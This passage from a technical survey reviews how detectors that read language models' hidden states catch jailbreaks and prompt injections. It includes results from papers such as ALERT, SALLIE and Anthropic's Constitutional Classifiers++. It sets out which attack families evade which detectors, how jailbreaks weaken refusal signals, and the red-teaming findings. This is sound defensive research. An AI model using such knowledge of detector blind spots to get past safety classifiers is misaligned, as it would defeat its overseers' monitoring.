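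The researchers used AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT as collections of harmful requests and did not check whether any prompt got the model to misbehave. The results are therefore weak evidence about disguised requests, although the paper refers to jailbreaks. The Llama and Gemma models were pre-trained versions that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, so the trend in them can hardly be a sign of refusal and may reflect how the prompts are written. With benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful ones in topic and phrasing, mean AUROC for monotonicity fell to between 0.35 and 0.44 on the three models, meaning that harmless prompts were usually scored as more suspicious than harmful ones.

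The evidence that the middle layers play a special role is also mixed. On Gemma, the AUROC for Kendall's τ drops from 0.796 to 0.458 at the last layer. But monotonicity, the measure with the highest scores, already reaches 0.931 on Llama 12% of the way through the network, and on Qwen3 it is still 0.929 at the end. Nearly any layer would have worked for this measure on these two models.

### Refusal and harmfulness are different signals

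A detector that measures refusal can only help if harmful prompts still produce some sign of refusal when the model is about to answer them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they do, and suggests that measuring harmfulness instead would work better.

In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, they compared the last token of the user's text with the last of the markers that the chat software adds after it. Llama 3 refused 96% of plain harmful requests with these markers and 58.9% without them.

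At each of the two tokens, Zhao and colleagues computed one average hidden state for harmful prompts that the model refused and another for harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the prompts that the model got wrong, meaning harmful prompts it answered and harmless prompts it refused. At the end of the user's text, these harmful prompts were mostly closer to the harmful average, and the harmless ones were closer to the harmless average. At the last marker the result was reversed, and the prompts grouped by whether the model refused them.

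Such groupings might be a coincidence, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. They defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, then pushed hidden states along it. On an ordinary request, pushing along either this direction or the refusal direction can make the model refuse. To distinguish the two, they added a question to harmless prompts that asked whether the prompt could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the model's reply from "No" to an affirmative one, while pushing along the refusal direction tended to leave it at "No". The model's assessment of a prompt is therefore at least partly separate from its decision to refuse.

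They report that certain jailbreak methods work by weakening the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal survives. A detector that read the refusal decision perfectly at the last marker would therefore add nothing to the model's own refusals. It would flag the prompts that the model was going to refuse anyway, including harmless ones, and miss every jailbreak that had worked. The first step of Gradient Cuff comes close to this. HiddenDetect reads the same final position but has less of this problem, perhaps because it uses middle layers, where some of the refusal signal may remain, and perhaps because many of its "refusal" words are about harm.

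Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on the harmfulness signal and found that it performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B across several jailbreak methods. It also kept working after the model was fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, which one would expect to break a detector based on refusal.

But harmfulness is harder to capture in one hand-made vector, because its direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal directions for different categories are much alike. A designer who switches to harmfulness may need several vectors and labelled examples for each, which would make the rule more like a trained classifier. The evidence also comes from averages on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so individual jailbreak prompts may well suppress the harmfulness signal too.

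The study also found that, at the last marker, Llama 3 and Qwen2 show strong refusal signals from early layers on, while Llama 2 shows them only in later layers. Zhang and colleagues object to fixed "safety layers" because the most informative layers differ between models and even between prompts. They describe HiddenDetect as monitoring a single layer, but it uses fourteen in LLaVA. Their objection still applies, because HiddenDetect uses the same fourteen layers for every prompt.

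### The same rules on other models

The strongest test of these rules is Zhang and colleagues' comparison from June 2026, which covers four models and ten attack families. None of the attacks in it were adapted to the detectors. The AUROCs for the three older rules, averaged over the ten attacks, are as follows:

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Results below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
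| HiddenDetect | 0.776 | 0.584 | 0.789 | 0.895 | 3 of 40 |
| GradSafe | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.380 | 18 of 40 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.647 | 0.432 | 0.600 | 0.668 | 12 of 40 |

Each rule does best on a model that its designers had worked with. Xie and colleagues developed GradSafe on Llama 2, Hu and colleagues tested Gradient Cuff on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and Jiang and colleagues published their layers for a version of LLaVA built on Vicuna. Some of the drop on other models may come from imperfect re-fitting by the new testers, who were comparing these rules with their own detector. But if every aligned model shared the signal, the results would not depend so much on which models the designers first studied.

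GradSafe depends on a model's safety training, which may explain its poor result on Vicuna, a model fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. But this can't be the entire explanation, because HiddenDetect also depends on refusal and does best on Vicuna.

The averages hide reversals between models within a single attack family. Against SAA, GradSafe scored 0.886 on Llama 2, 0.065 on Llama 3, 0.043 on Mistral and 0.012 on Vicuna. PAP, which rewrites a request as a persuasive appeal, was HiddenDetect's worst attack on Llama 2, at 0.432, and its best on Llama 3, at 0.811. No fixed sign is right in all of these cases, so an operator would have to test the rule on the particular model and attack. That requires collecting jailbreak examples, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

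A trained version of GradSafe can also show such reversals. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which presents the same Learning to Detect system as Liang and colleagues' paper, tested GradSafe-Adapt on LLaVA. The AUROC was 1.000 against MML but 0.056 against UMK, only slightly above the untrained version's 0.03. Logistic regression can change the weight given to each cosine, including the weight's sign, but it can adjust only for attacks like those in its training data.

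The figures for Gradient Cuff need some caution because they differ widely between tests. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, with ordinary instructions as the benign prompts, it caught 90% of GCG attacks, which append a computed string of tokens, at a 5% FPR. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.855. The large comparison gives 0.570 for GCG on Llama 2, the model that Zhang and colleagues name when summarising their test. Its benign prompts came from ToxicChat and OR-Bench, which may account for much of the difference. Another possible cause is that Gradient Cuff doesn't reduce neatly to one score. A prompt that the model always refuses has a slope of zero, as does a harmless request for a recipe, so ranking by slope alone would place some of the most obviously harmful prompts among the safest.

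### Why anyone would still use a rule

Of the rule-based detectors, HiddenDetect has held up best, and it works well on the kind of model it was designed for, those that take images. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on such models, its scores averaged 0.928 on LLaVA and 0.878 on Qwen-VL, higher than every other detector they tested except their own. On MM-SafetyBench with LLaVA, it also beat theirs, 0.968 to 0.911.

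Rules also need very little data. HiddenDetect uses a word list and twelve prompts, GradSafe uses four prompts, and Gradient Cuff needs only benign prompts to set its threshold. This makes rules practical for an operator with a new model and no collection of attacks. Using so few examples also limits overfitting to known jailbreaks, but it makes the choice of each example more important.

The scores from these rules are easy to inspect. If HiddenDetect flags a customer's question, an engineer can look up which words scored highly and at which layers, and might find that the flag came from "illegal" rather than "sorry". A neural network's output includes no such explanation. Inspectable scores make mistakes easier to diagnose, but the rules still raise false alarms on pseudo-malicious prompts and miss most attacks designed to evade them.

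Unlike GradSafe and Gradient Cuff, HiddenDetect and the entropy trend add little computation to the model's normal work, only some multiplications by the vocabulary matrix.

More elaborate detectors are not always better. In the comparison on four text models, HiddenDetect, which uses a word list, averaged 0.761 over all models and attacks, while the trained classifier HSF averaged 0.717. HSF scored higher on Llama 3 (0.631 to 0.584) and Mistral (0.808 to 0.789), but HiddenDetect scored much higher on Vicuna.

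## Lightweight classifiers trained on hidden features

A trained classifier learns from labelled prompts which way attacks move the hidden state, so its designer doesn't need to know this in advance. This avoids the fixed sign that made GradSafe fail on Mistral and Vicuna. However, this approach assumes that the two classes are separable in the chosen layer, usually by a flat boundary, and that unseen attacks will fall on the same side of that boundary as the malicious training examples.

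A designer can check the first assumption with the prompts already available, but checking the second requires attacks the classifier has never seen. Published results depend heavily on how researchers choose those attacks.

### What a logistic-regression probe learns

The simplest probe applies logistic regression to h, the hidden state of one token at one layer. It assumes that the log-odds of a prompt being malicious are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

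log( p / (1 − p) ) = w · h + b

Here p is the probability that the prompt is malicious, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is the constant. Solving for p gives the score:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The log-odds are exactly linear if benign and malicious hidden states follow two normal distributions that differ only in their averages. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the jailbreak classifier's log-odds are x₁ + 4x₂ − 8.5 if jailbreak prompts vary as much as benign ones and make up half of all prompts. The jailbreak prompt at (1, 4) then gets a p of 0.9998, and the well-disguised prompt at (1, 1) gets 0.03.

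Real hidden states needn't follow this pattern, so training estimates w and b directly from labelled prompts. Let y be 1 for a malicious prompt and 0 for a benign one. The probability that the probe gives to the full set of correct labels is a product with one factor per prompt, either p or 1 − p. The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, the cross-entropy loss, to which designers usually add a penalty on large weights:

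L = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ‖w‖²

If both prompts were in the training data with the label "malicious", the well-disguised one would add 3.5 to this sum and the ordinary jailbreak prompt would add 0.0002. Training therefore adjusts the boundary mainly in response to prompts that are close to it or on the wrong side.

Flagging prompts with p above a threshold t is the same as flagging those for which w · h + b exceeds log(t / (1 − t)), so the boundary is flat and perpendicular to w. Changing the threshold moves the boundary along w but doesn't rotate it, so no threshold will separate a new attack from benign prompts if they don't differ in that direction.

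The penalty matters because hidden states have many dimensions. In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any labelling of three points that aren't in a row. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for d + 1 points in general position. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on 1,600 prompts, such as the one Tehabsim and colleagues built, could separate them perfectly even if the labels were random. Perfect separation of the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the model represents harm along one direction.

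Cross-validation guards against this kind of overfitting, and designers often use it to choose the layer. They divide the training prompts into, say, five parts, fit a probe for each layer on four of them and measure its AUROC on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then keep the layer with the highest average AUROC and refit its probe on all the training prompts.

### More tokens and more planes

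Hidden State Filtering (HSF; Qian and Sha, 2024) joins the final-layer hidden states of the last k tokens into one vector and passes it to a small classifier, which flags the prompt if the output is above 0.5. Qian and Sha call the classifier a neural network, but the formula they give is logistic regression. They also insert a vector of zeros between the tokens' hidden states to help the classifier distinguish them. This probably has no effect, because zeros add nothing to a weighted sum.

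The Llama 2 version of HSF was trained on 6,000 harmful requests and 6,000 benign instructions, with no jailbreak templates added. At k = 7, each prompt has 28,672 features, more than twice the number of training prompts, so a flat boundary could almost certainly separate the training prompts however they were labeled.

Qian and Sha tried every k from 1 to 8. For each k, the table gives the AUROC on ordinary data and the success rates of two attacks that wrap a request in a template. An attack succeeds if it passes the detector and gets an unsafe answer from Llama 2.

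| Tokens read (k) | AUROC | ReNeLLM success | DeepInception success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 20% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 23% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.9994 | 21% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.9994 | 23% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 21% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 21% | 58% |
| 6 | 0.9997 | 29% | 60% |
| 7 | 0.9999 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 31% | 66% |

HSF's main results for Llama 2 use k = 7, where none of the six attacks tested succeeds more than 1% of the time. With one token more or fewer, two of these attacks succeed at least as often as they do with no detector, so HSF must have missed nearly all of the successful attempts. The AUROC doesn't reveal this problem, since it is the same at k = 1, 5 and 7. Without these two attacks to test on, a designer would have had no reason to choose seven tokens.

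Zhang and colleagues got a much weaker result when they tested HSF themselves. With the threshold set for a 5% FPR, it flagged 38% of GCG attacks.

The Safety Polytope, or SaP, changes the shape of the boundary. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe the safe region by several linear conditions that must all hold. Each condition allows one side of a plane, called a half-space, and the region where all the half-spaces overlap is the polytope. If f(x) stands for the features of a prompt, φⱼ for the direction of plane j and ξⱼ for its offset, the score is the worst violation:

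s(x) = maxⱼ ( φⱼ · f(x) − ξⱼ )

A score above zero means that the prompt breaks at least one condition, and the detector flags it.

Several planes help most when attacks differ from benign prompts in opposite directions, as happened with GradSafe's signal. Suppose benign prompts have a feature value near 0, one attack family is near 4 and another is near −4. A single cut-off can't catch both families without also flagging the benign prompts. Flagging any prompt that violates either x ≤ 3 or −x ≤ 3 catches both. For the second family, the terms are −4 − 3 = −7 and 4 − 3 = 1, so the score is 1.

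In training, a safe prompt adds to the loss unless it meets every condition with a margin to spare. An unsafe prompt has to break only one condition, which the algorithm assigns to it. Because SaP learns from both kinds of prompt, it belongs with the classifiers. The loss encourages planes only where there are unsafe training examples, so an attack that leaves the benign region on a side with no plane will go undetected.

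The planes are flat in the space of features f(x), which can differ from the raw hidden state. Chen and colleagues first pass the hidden state through a small trained layer, the concept encoder, that sets negative values to zero. A plane in the encoder's output can correspond to a bent surface in the space of hidden states. They report that the encoder makes individual planes easier to interpret. For instance, one plane responded mainly to bullying, although the training data was labeled only "safe" or "unsafe".

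On BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe text, accuracy for Ministral-8B rose from 76.8% with one plane to 82.5% with forty. One plane therefore accounted for most of the accuracy, and many of the others were rarely used. On held-out data from the attack experiments, an ordinary neural classifier with as many parameters as the polytope scored 97.3% on Llama 2, compared with 91.2% for the polytope, and did better by 2 to 4 points on the other two models.

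Chen and colleagues prefer the polytope because they use it mainly for steering, which moves an unsafe hidden state back into the safe region while the model writes. Steering cut the average success rate of nine attacks on Ministral from 55.8% to 3.3% and barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Using the same polytope to reject prompts instead lowered that score from 63.4% to 28.5%, evidently because the detector rejected a large share of the harmless exam questions.

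The number of planes needed also depends on the features. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) found that only two planes per category of harm were needed when the classifier used the output of a sparse autoencoder instead of hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each hidden state with a few active features from a large set. For some categories, a cone tended to work better than flat planes.

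### Which malicious prompts to train on

A classifier trained on plain harmful requests and ordinary instructions learns to tell them apart. It may rely on topic, vocabulary or the model's readiness to refuse, and the labels aren't enough to tell which. Plain harmful requests are easy to collect and don't go out of date. But they contain no disguises, so the classifier catches a jailbreak prompt only if the features it relies on are still present when the request is disguised.

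Training on known jailbreak prompts can teach a classifier which features of a harmful request survive the disguise. But the classifier can more easily learn to recognise the disguise itself, such as a long role-play or a string of odd symbols. It will then miss the same request in a new disguise and flag harmless prompts that resemble the old one. Putting benign requests into the same templates can help prevent this. Qian and Sha appear to have done so for Mistral, which they considered poorly aligned, by adding jailbreak templates to 750 harmful and 750 benign queries from their data.

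Changing the benign half of the training data can also reduce attack detection. Zhang and colleagues added pseudo-malicious prompts, labelled benign, to the training data of HSF and SaP. HSF's FPR on such prompts fell from 32% to 27%, but its TPR on GCG attacks fell from 38% to 23%. SaP's FPR fell from 3% to 1%, and its TPR from 73% to 41%. We would expect both rates to fall if pseudo-malicious prompts and GCG attacks overlap in the features these classifiers use.

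In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier trained only on benign prompts and plain harmful requests can tell jailbreak prompts from benign ones. They call this setting "zero-shot". In their terms, a "full-shot" test uses only attacks that were in the training data, and a "few-shot" test includes some that weren't. They count HSF as full-shot, but its Llama 2 version doesn't fit that definition.

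ALERT, a detector by Lin and colleagues, reads the feed-forward step of the fourth layer rather than the layer's hidden state. In many current models, this step computes two vectors from the same input, which they call gating features and context features, and multiplies them entry by entry. Multiplication can hide a signal. If the gate is 0.01, a change in the context feature from 2 to 5 changes the product only from 0.02 to 0.05. ALERT reads both vectors before the multiplication and trains a small neural network on each.

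To find out whether these vectors were better than hidden states, Lin and colleagues computed a relative difference for every entry i:

RD(i) = | mean for the compared prompts − mean for harmful requests | / standard deviation for harmful requests

A useful entry has a high value for benign prompts and a low one for jailbreak prompts. The 200 entries with the largest gap between the two were selected. Many entries in the gating and context features exceeded 1 for benign prompts, while all stayed below 1 for jailbreak prompts. No hidden-state entry exceeded 1 for either type of prompt.

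ALERT also averages over all tokens, giving less weight to tokens far from the average token in ordinary text, to reduce the effect of gibberish in a template. Lin and colleagues added the three changes one at a time on Llama 3. The table gives accuracy on test sets that were about half benign, so 50% is roughly chance.

| Features | AutoDAN | Adaptive Attack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three changes | 48.6% | 55.8% | 75.5% |
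| Fourth layer | 49.0% | 64.9% | 93.8% |
| Gating and context features | 93.8% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Token weights | 97.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

In the first two rows, the classifier caught no AutoDAN prompts. It had learned to tell harmful requests from benign ones, and it classified the AutoDAN prompts as benign. With other features from the same layer and no new training prompts, it caught most of them. The second assumption can therefore fail for one set of features and hold for another in the same model.

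ALERT's accuracy, averaged over three attacks and three sets of requests, was 96.3% on Llama 3, 94.4% on Mistral and 90.0% on Vicuna. The classifier never trained on AutoDAN, but AutoDAN still influenced its design, because Lin and colleagues chose the fourth layer after comparing benign, harmful and AutoDAN prompts. The tests were also small. The percentages for XSTest mostly fit a set of 79 prompts, far too few to measure an FPR of 1%. ALERT's large lead over some older detectors may partly reflect the thresholds used. GradSafe often scored about 50% because it flagged almost nothing, and a lower threshold might have changed that.

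### Random splits and held-out datasets

Researchers often pool their labelled prompts, train the classifier on a random four-fifths and report its accuracy on the rest. If the malicious half consists of ten jailbreak templates, each filled with 100 different requests, a random split will almost certainly put every template in both the training and test sets. The test then measures how well the classifier recognises templates it was trained on, and doesn't show whether it would detect a new one.

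The source of the prompts can also reveal their label. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) assembles 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts and merges two that use the same system prompts. Of the 17 that remain, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. In those eleven, a classifier can get every label right by recognising the dataset from the prompts' length, formatting or style. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't prevent this because each fold contains prompts from every dataset. It may even lead to choosing the layer that identifies datasets best.

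A stricter test is to train the classifier on all datasets but one, evaluate it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, report that AUROC in *When Benchmarks Lie* was 0.08 to 0.16 lower under this test than under cross-validation. The cause of this gap is less well established than its size. The dataset-specific clues identified in *When Benchmarks Lie* did not account for it, though such clues are the obvious explanation.

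David and Fomin ran the stricter test on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. Those nine cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Prompt injections are instructions meant to override the operator's, often planted in a document or web page that the model reads. The main probe is a logistic regression on the hidden features of one token at a late layer, with every feature rescaled to the same average and spread.

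One variant takes little extra compute. After the user's message, the software adds a 29-token suffix that tells the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the suffix. The software then removes the suffix from the model's working memory so that it doesn't change the reply to the user.

Averaged over the nine held-out datasets, the results were:

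| Model | AUROC, no suffix | AUROC, suffix | TPR at 1% FPR, no suffix | TPR at 1% FPR, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |

Without the suffix, the probes rank unseen attacks fairly well but miss more than two thirds of them at a 1% FPR. On WildJailbreak, a large jailbreak dataset, the Llama probe has an AUROC of 0.917 but a TPR of only 18%. The suffix raises the TPR to 43%, which still leaves most of the attacks undetected.

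The wording of the suffix had little effect on AUROC. Asking Llama to classify the input as "A" or "B", without defining the labels, gave an AUROC of 0.934, compared with 0.936 for "malicious" or "benign". But at a 1% FPR, the meaningless labels reduced the TPR to 22%, from 31% without any suffix, a drop that the AUROC comparison doesn't show.

David and Fomin tested the assumption of a single flat boundary on Gemma. For each source of attacks, they computed the direction from the average benign hidden state to the average malicious one. Without a classification suffix, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18, so each source could be separable from benign prompts but not by the same boundary. With the suffix, the average cosine rose to 0.90, and a direction computed from all but one source separated the remaining source from benign prompts with an AUROC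 of about 0.93, up from 0.74. Llama and Qwen scored 0.93 and 0.96 on this test without the suffix, so not all models have this difficulty.

The benefit seen with probes that read one token also appeared with probes that pool over all tokens, a type that Google developed for its Gemini models. The pooling probes benefited in 110 of 120 combinations of suffix, model, layer and probe.

A held-out dataset can still contain a kind of attack that appears in the training data, though. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plain harmful requests, and when one is the test, the other stays in the training data. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on AdvBench for all three models, even without the suffix. The benchmarks also use chat-style prompts, so they don't test how the probes handle long conversations or the output of software tools.

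### Several detectors on the same splits

Detectors are hard to compare when every team chooses its own training and test data. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares several detectors on the same splits, with jailbreaks and prompt injections delivered as text or images.

Their own detector, SALLIE, replaces the flat boundary with a nearest-neighbour comparison. It stores the hidden states of about 65,000 labelled examples and, at each layer, finds the k examples nearest to a new prompt. The layer's score is the fraction of these that are malicious, so three out of five gives 0.6. SALLIE averages these scores over a range of adjacent layers. Its boundary can take almost any shape, but detection still depends on new attacks having hidden states close to those of stored ones.

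For nearly every internal-signal detector, Azov and colleagues chose the threshold that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of benign validation examples. The comparison includes PIShield, a classifier that reads the last token at one selected layer, and the nearest-neighbour version of Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), the detector by Hua and colleagues. These are the results on text:

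| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Injections missed | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 17% | 70% | 2% |
| PIShield | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| RCS on Gemma-3 | 31% | 31% | 4% |
| RCS on Phi-3.5 | 17% | 0% | 32% |
| SALLIE on Gemma-3 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini as a judge | 7% | 1% | 0% |

No internal detector in the table stayed within the 0.1% limit on the test data, and PIShield flagged everything. This is probably because the benign test texts were harmless counterparts of the prompt injections, and such counterparts resemble attacks more closely than ordinary benign text does.

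A detector can score most jailbreaks above harmless inputs and still perform poorly if its threshold is badly set. On images, SALLIE with Phi-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.50 when it used a threshold shared between models. F1 combines precision and TPR, and a perfect detector scores 1. Recalibrating only the threshold raised F1 to 0.99, with no false alarms on the test set.

Recalibration won't help if the features miss an entire source of attacks. On Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 99% of the injections from the image benchmark VPI-Bench but none of the 140 from Astra, another image benchmark. On Phi-3.5, it caught every injection from both. Averaging over every token instead of reading only the last one raised detection on Astra to 76% on Gemma-3, but also pushed the FPR on text above 80%.

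Using the same splits makes the comparison fairer, but the text injections in the training and test sets still come from the same collection, though no example is in both. The text jailbreaks come from StrongREJECT, which is mainly a collection of harmful requests. Azov and colleagues leave testing on entirely held-out sources to future work.

The most accurate detector on text was GPT-4.1-Mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model that read each prompt and judged it without any training for the task. Internal classifiers did better on images, where GPT-4.1-Mini missed 33% of jailbreaks and 23% of injections. The fully calibrated version of SALLIE on Phi-3.5 missed no jailbreaks or injections in images, but it flagged 11% of the benign images.

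## Classifier probes in deployed systems

Commercial operators can rarely accept a false alarm rate as high as SALLIE's and usually need to flag no more than about 0.1% of their traffic. They also pay for every check on every request. Users see replies while the model is still writing them, so a detector that covers replies can't wait for the last token. Detectors also have to handle some prompts as long as several books.

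Two papers from January 2026 describe how large developers dealt with these constraints. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that protects Anthropic's Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) presents probes that detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Both teams tested their own employer's product, partly on user traffic, so outsiders can't easily repeat the main results.

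### Reading the reply as well as the prompt

Most of the detectors described so far decide before the model answers. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, also checked the answer. They were two separate language models, one for the prompt and one for the answer. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution".

Cunningham and colleagues found that checking the prompt and the reply separately left gaps. A disguised request may become recognisable only when the model starts to answer it, and a reply in coded language may look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. They therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then continually checks the prompt and reply together as the model writes.

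Red-teamers, who deliberately try to get past the safeguards, found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new exchange classifier, less than half the rate. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to process every reply. Cunningham and colleagues turned to probes mainly because of this cost. Probes can also follow a reply as the model writes it.

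### A score for every token

Their probe is a logistic regression like those in the previous section, but it produces a score at every token of the exchange. It joins the token's hidden states from all layers into one long vector, ψ(t), and computes the log-odds that the exchange is harmful:

z(t) = w · ψ(t) + b

A single odd token can get a very high score, and in a live system one flag is enough to stop the reply. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

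s(t) = [ z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15) ] / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −2. The last token alone would give a probability of harm of 0.9997, but the average score of −1.4 gives 0.20. Sixteen tokens in a row that each score 2 give 0.88, so sustained moderate scores raise the probability more than a single high score does. In live use, the probe replaces this average with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score into the previous average, so the software has to store only one number between tokens.

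Training raises another difficulty, because each label applies to an entire exchange. Many harmful exchanges begin with words that could just as well begin a harmless one. With the ordinary loss, the probe would learn to give such openings a probability of about 50%, even though they contain nothing harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

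weight(t) = exp(s(t)) / Σᵤ exp(s(u))

The loss for the exchange is the weighted sum of the cross-entropy losses at all positions. For example, if an exchange has three positions with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998.

| Label of the exchange | Plain average of the losses | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

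If the exchange is harmful, the high score at the third position is correct, and the low scores at the first two add little to the weighted loss. If the exchange is harmless, the third score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is about three times the plain average.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on roughly 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of the real ChatGPT conversations in the WildChat dataset. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and combining them worked best. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and using fewer layers gave worse results. The probe beat a small language-model classifier and came close to a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more benign scientific requests than either did. The 1.4% may be slightly too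 low, because an attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the model had written part of a harmful answer.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe estimate excludes the work of computing the hidden states, which the main model does anyway.

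### Passing doubtful cases to a second classifier

In a cascade, a cheap detector checks all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂, and a share p of the traffic goes on to the second, the mean cost is

c₁ + p × c₂

If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per request, the second uses 100, and 5% of requests are passed on, the mean is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per request. Sending every request straight to the second stage would use 100.

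Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the first model's compute is one unit, the cascade used an average of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first model accounted for 77% of this, so reducing the second model's compute would have saved little. Replacing the first model with a probe removed most of the compute and cut the traffic passed on to about 5.5%. If the probe's own compute is ignored, the average falls to 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, about an eighth of the earlier figure. This agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

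In a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't affect the user, so the first threshold can be low. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, and improving the second stage can't raise this above 95%.

In the final version, the system combines the two stages' scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the language-model classifier. The combination works well because the two make different mistakes. On the red-teaming data, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller language-model classifier's scores did. The hidden states add more new information than a second language model that reads the same text.

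Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which recorded the system's decisions without acting on them. The system would have refused 0.05% of all requests and fewer than 1% of the cases that the probe escalated.

| System | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Requests refused on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming queries |
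|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its 2025 system, but their own rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Their four rates come from different periods of traffic, so small differences may mean little. The rates also include correct refusals of real attacks, and nobody knows how many attacks in the same traffic went undetected.

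### What the human red-teamers found

The red-teamers looked for one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Anthropic gave them online access to the protected model and offered rewards of up to $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The serious weaknesses counted in the table are high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning methods that worked on more than five questions. A method that worked on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

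The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The rebuilt 2025 system had four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each, and the exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours.

The ranking of the systems is uncertain because there were so few discoveries. If the final system were as weak as the cascade of two language models, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 discoveries on average, and would produce one or none about 48% of the time. Even a system as weak as the 2025 design would produce one or none about 12% of the time. Both percentages assume that discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate. Anthropic also changed the conditions before testing the two cascades, replacing four of the eight questions, raising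 the top reward and giving red-teamers sample questions with their grading lists.

The cascade without a probe shows the risk of relying on a bounty programme alone. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert result for the final system. The bounty participants also couldn't read the model's hidden states, so the results don't apply to attackers with full access.

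During development and red-teaming, Anthropic found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. Academic tests of a detector on stored prompts can't reveal such bugs.

### Gemini and very long prompts

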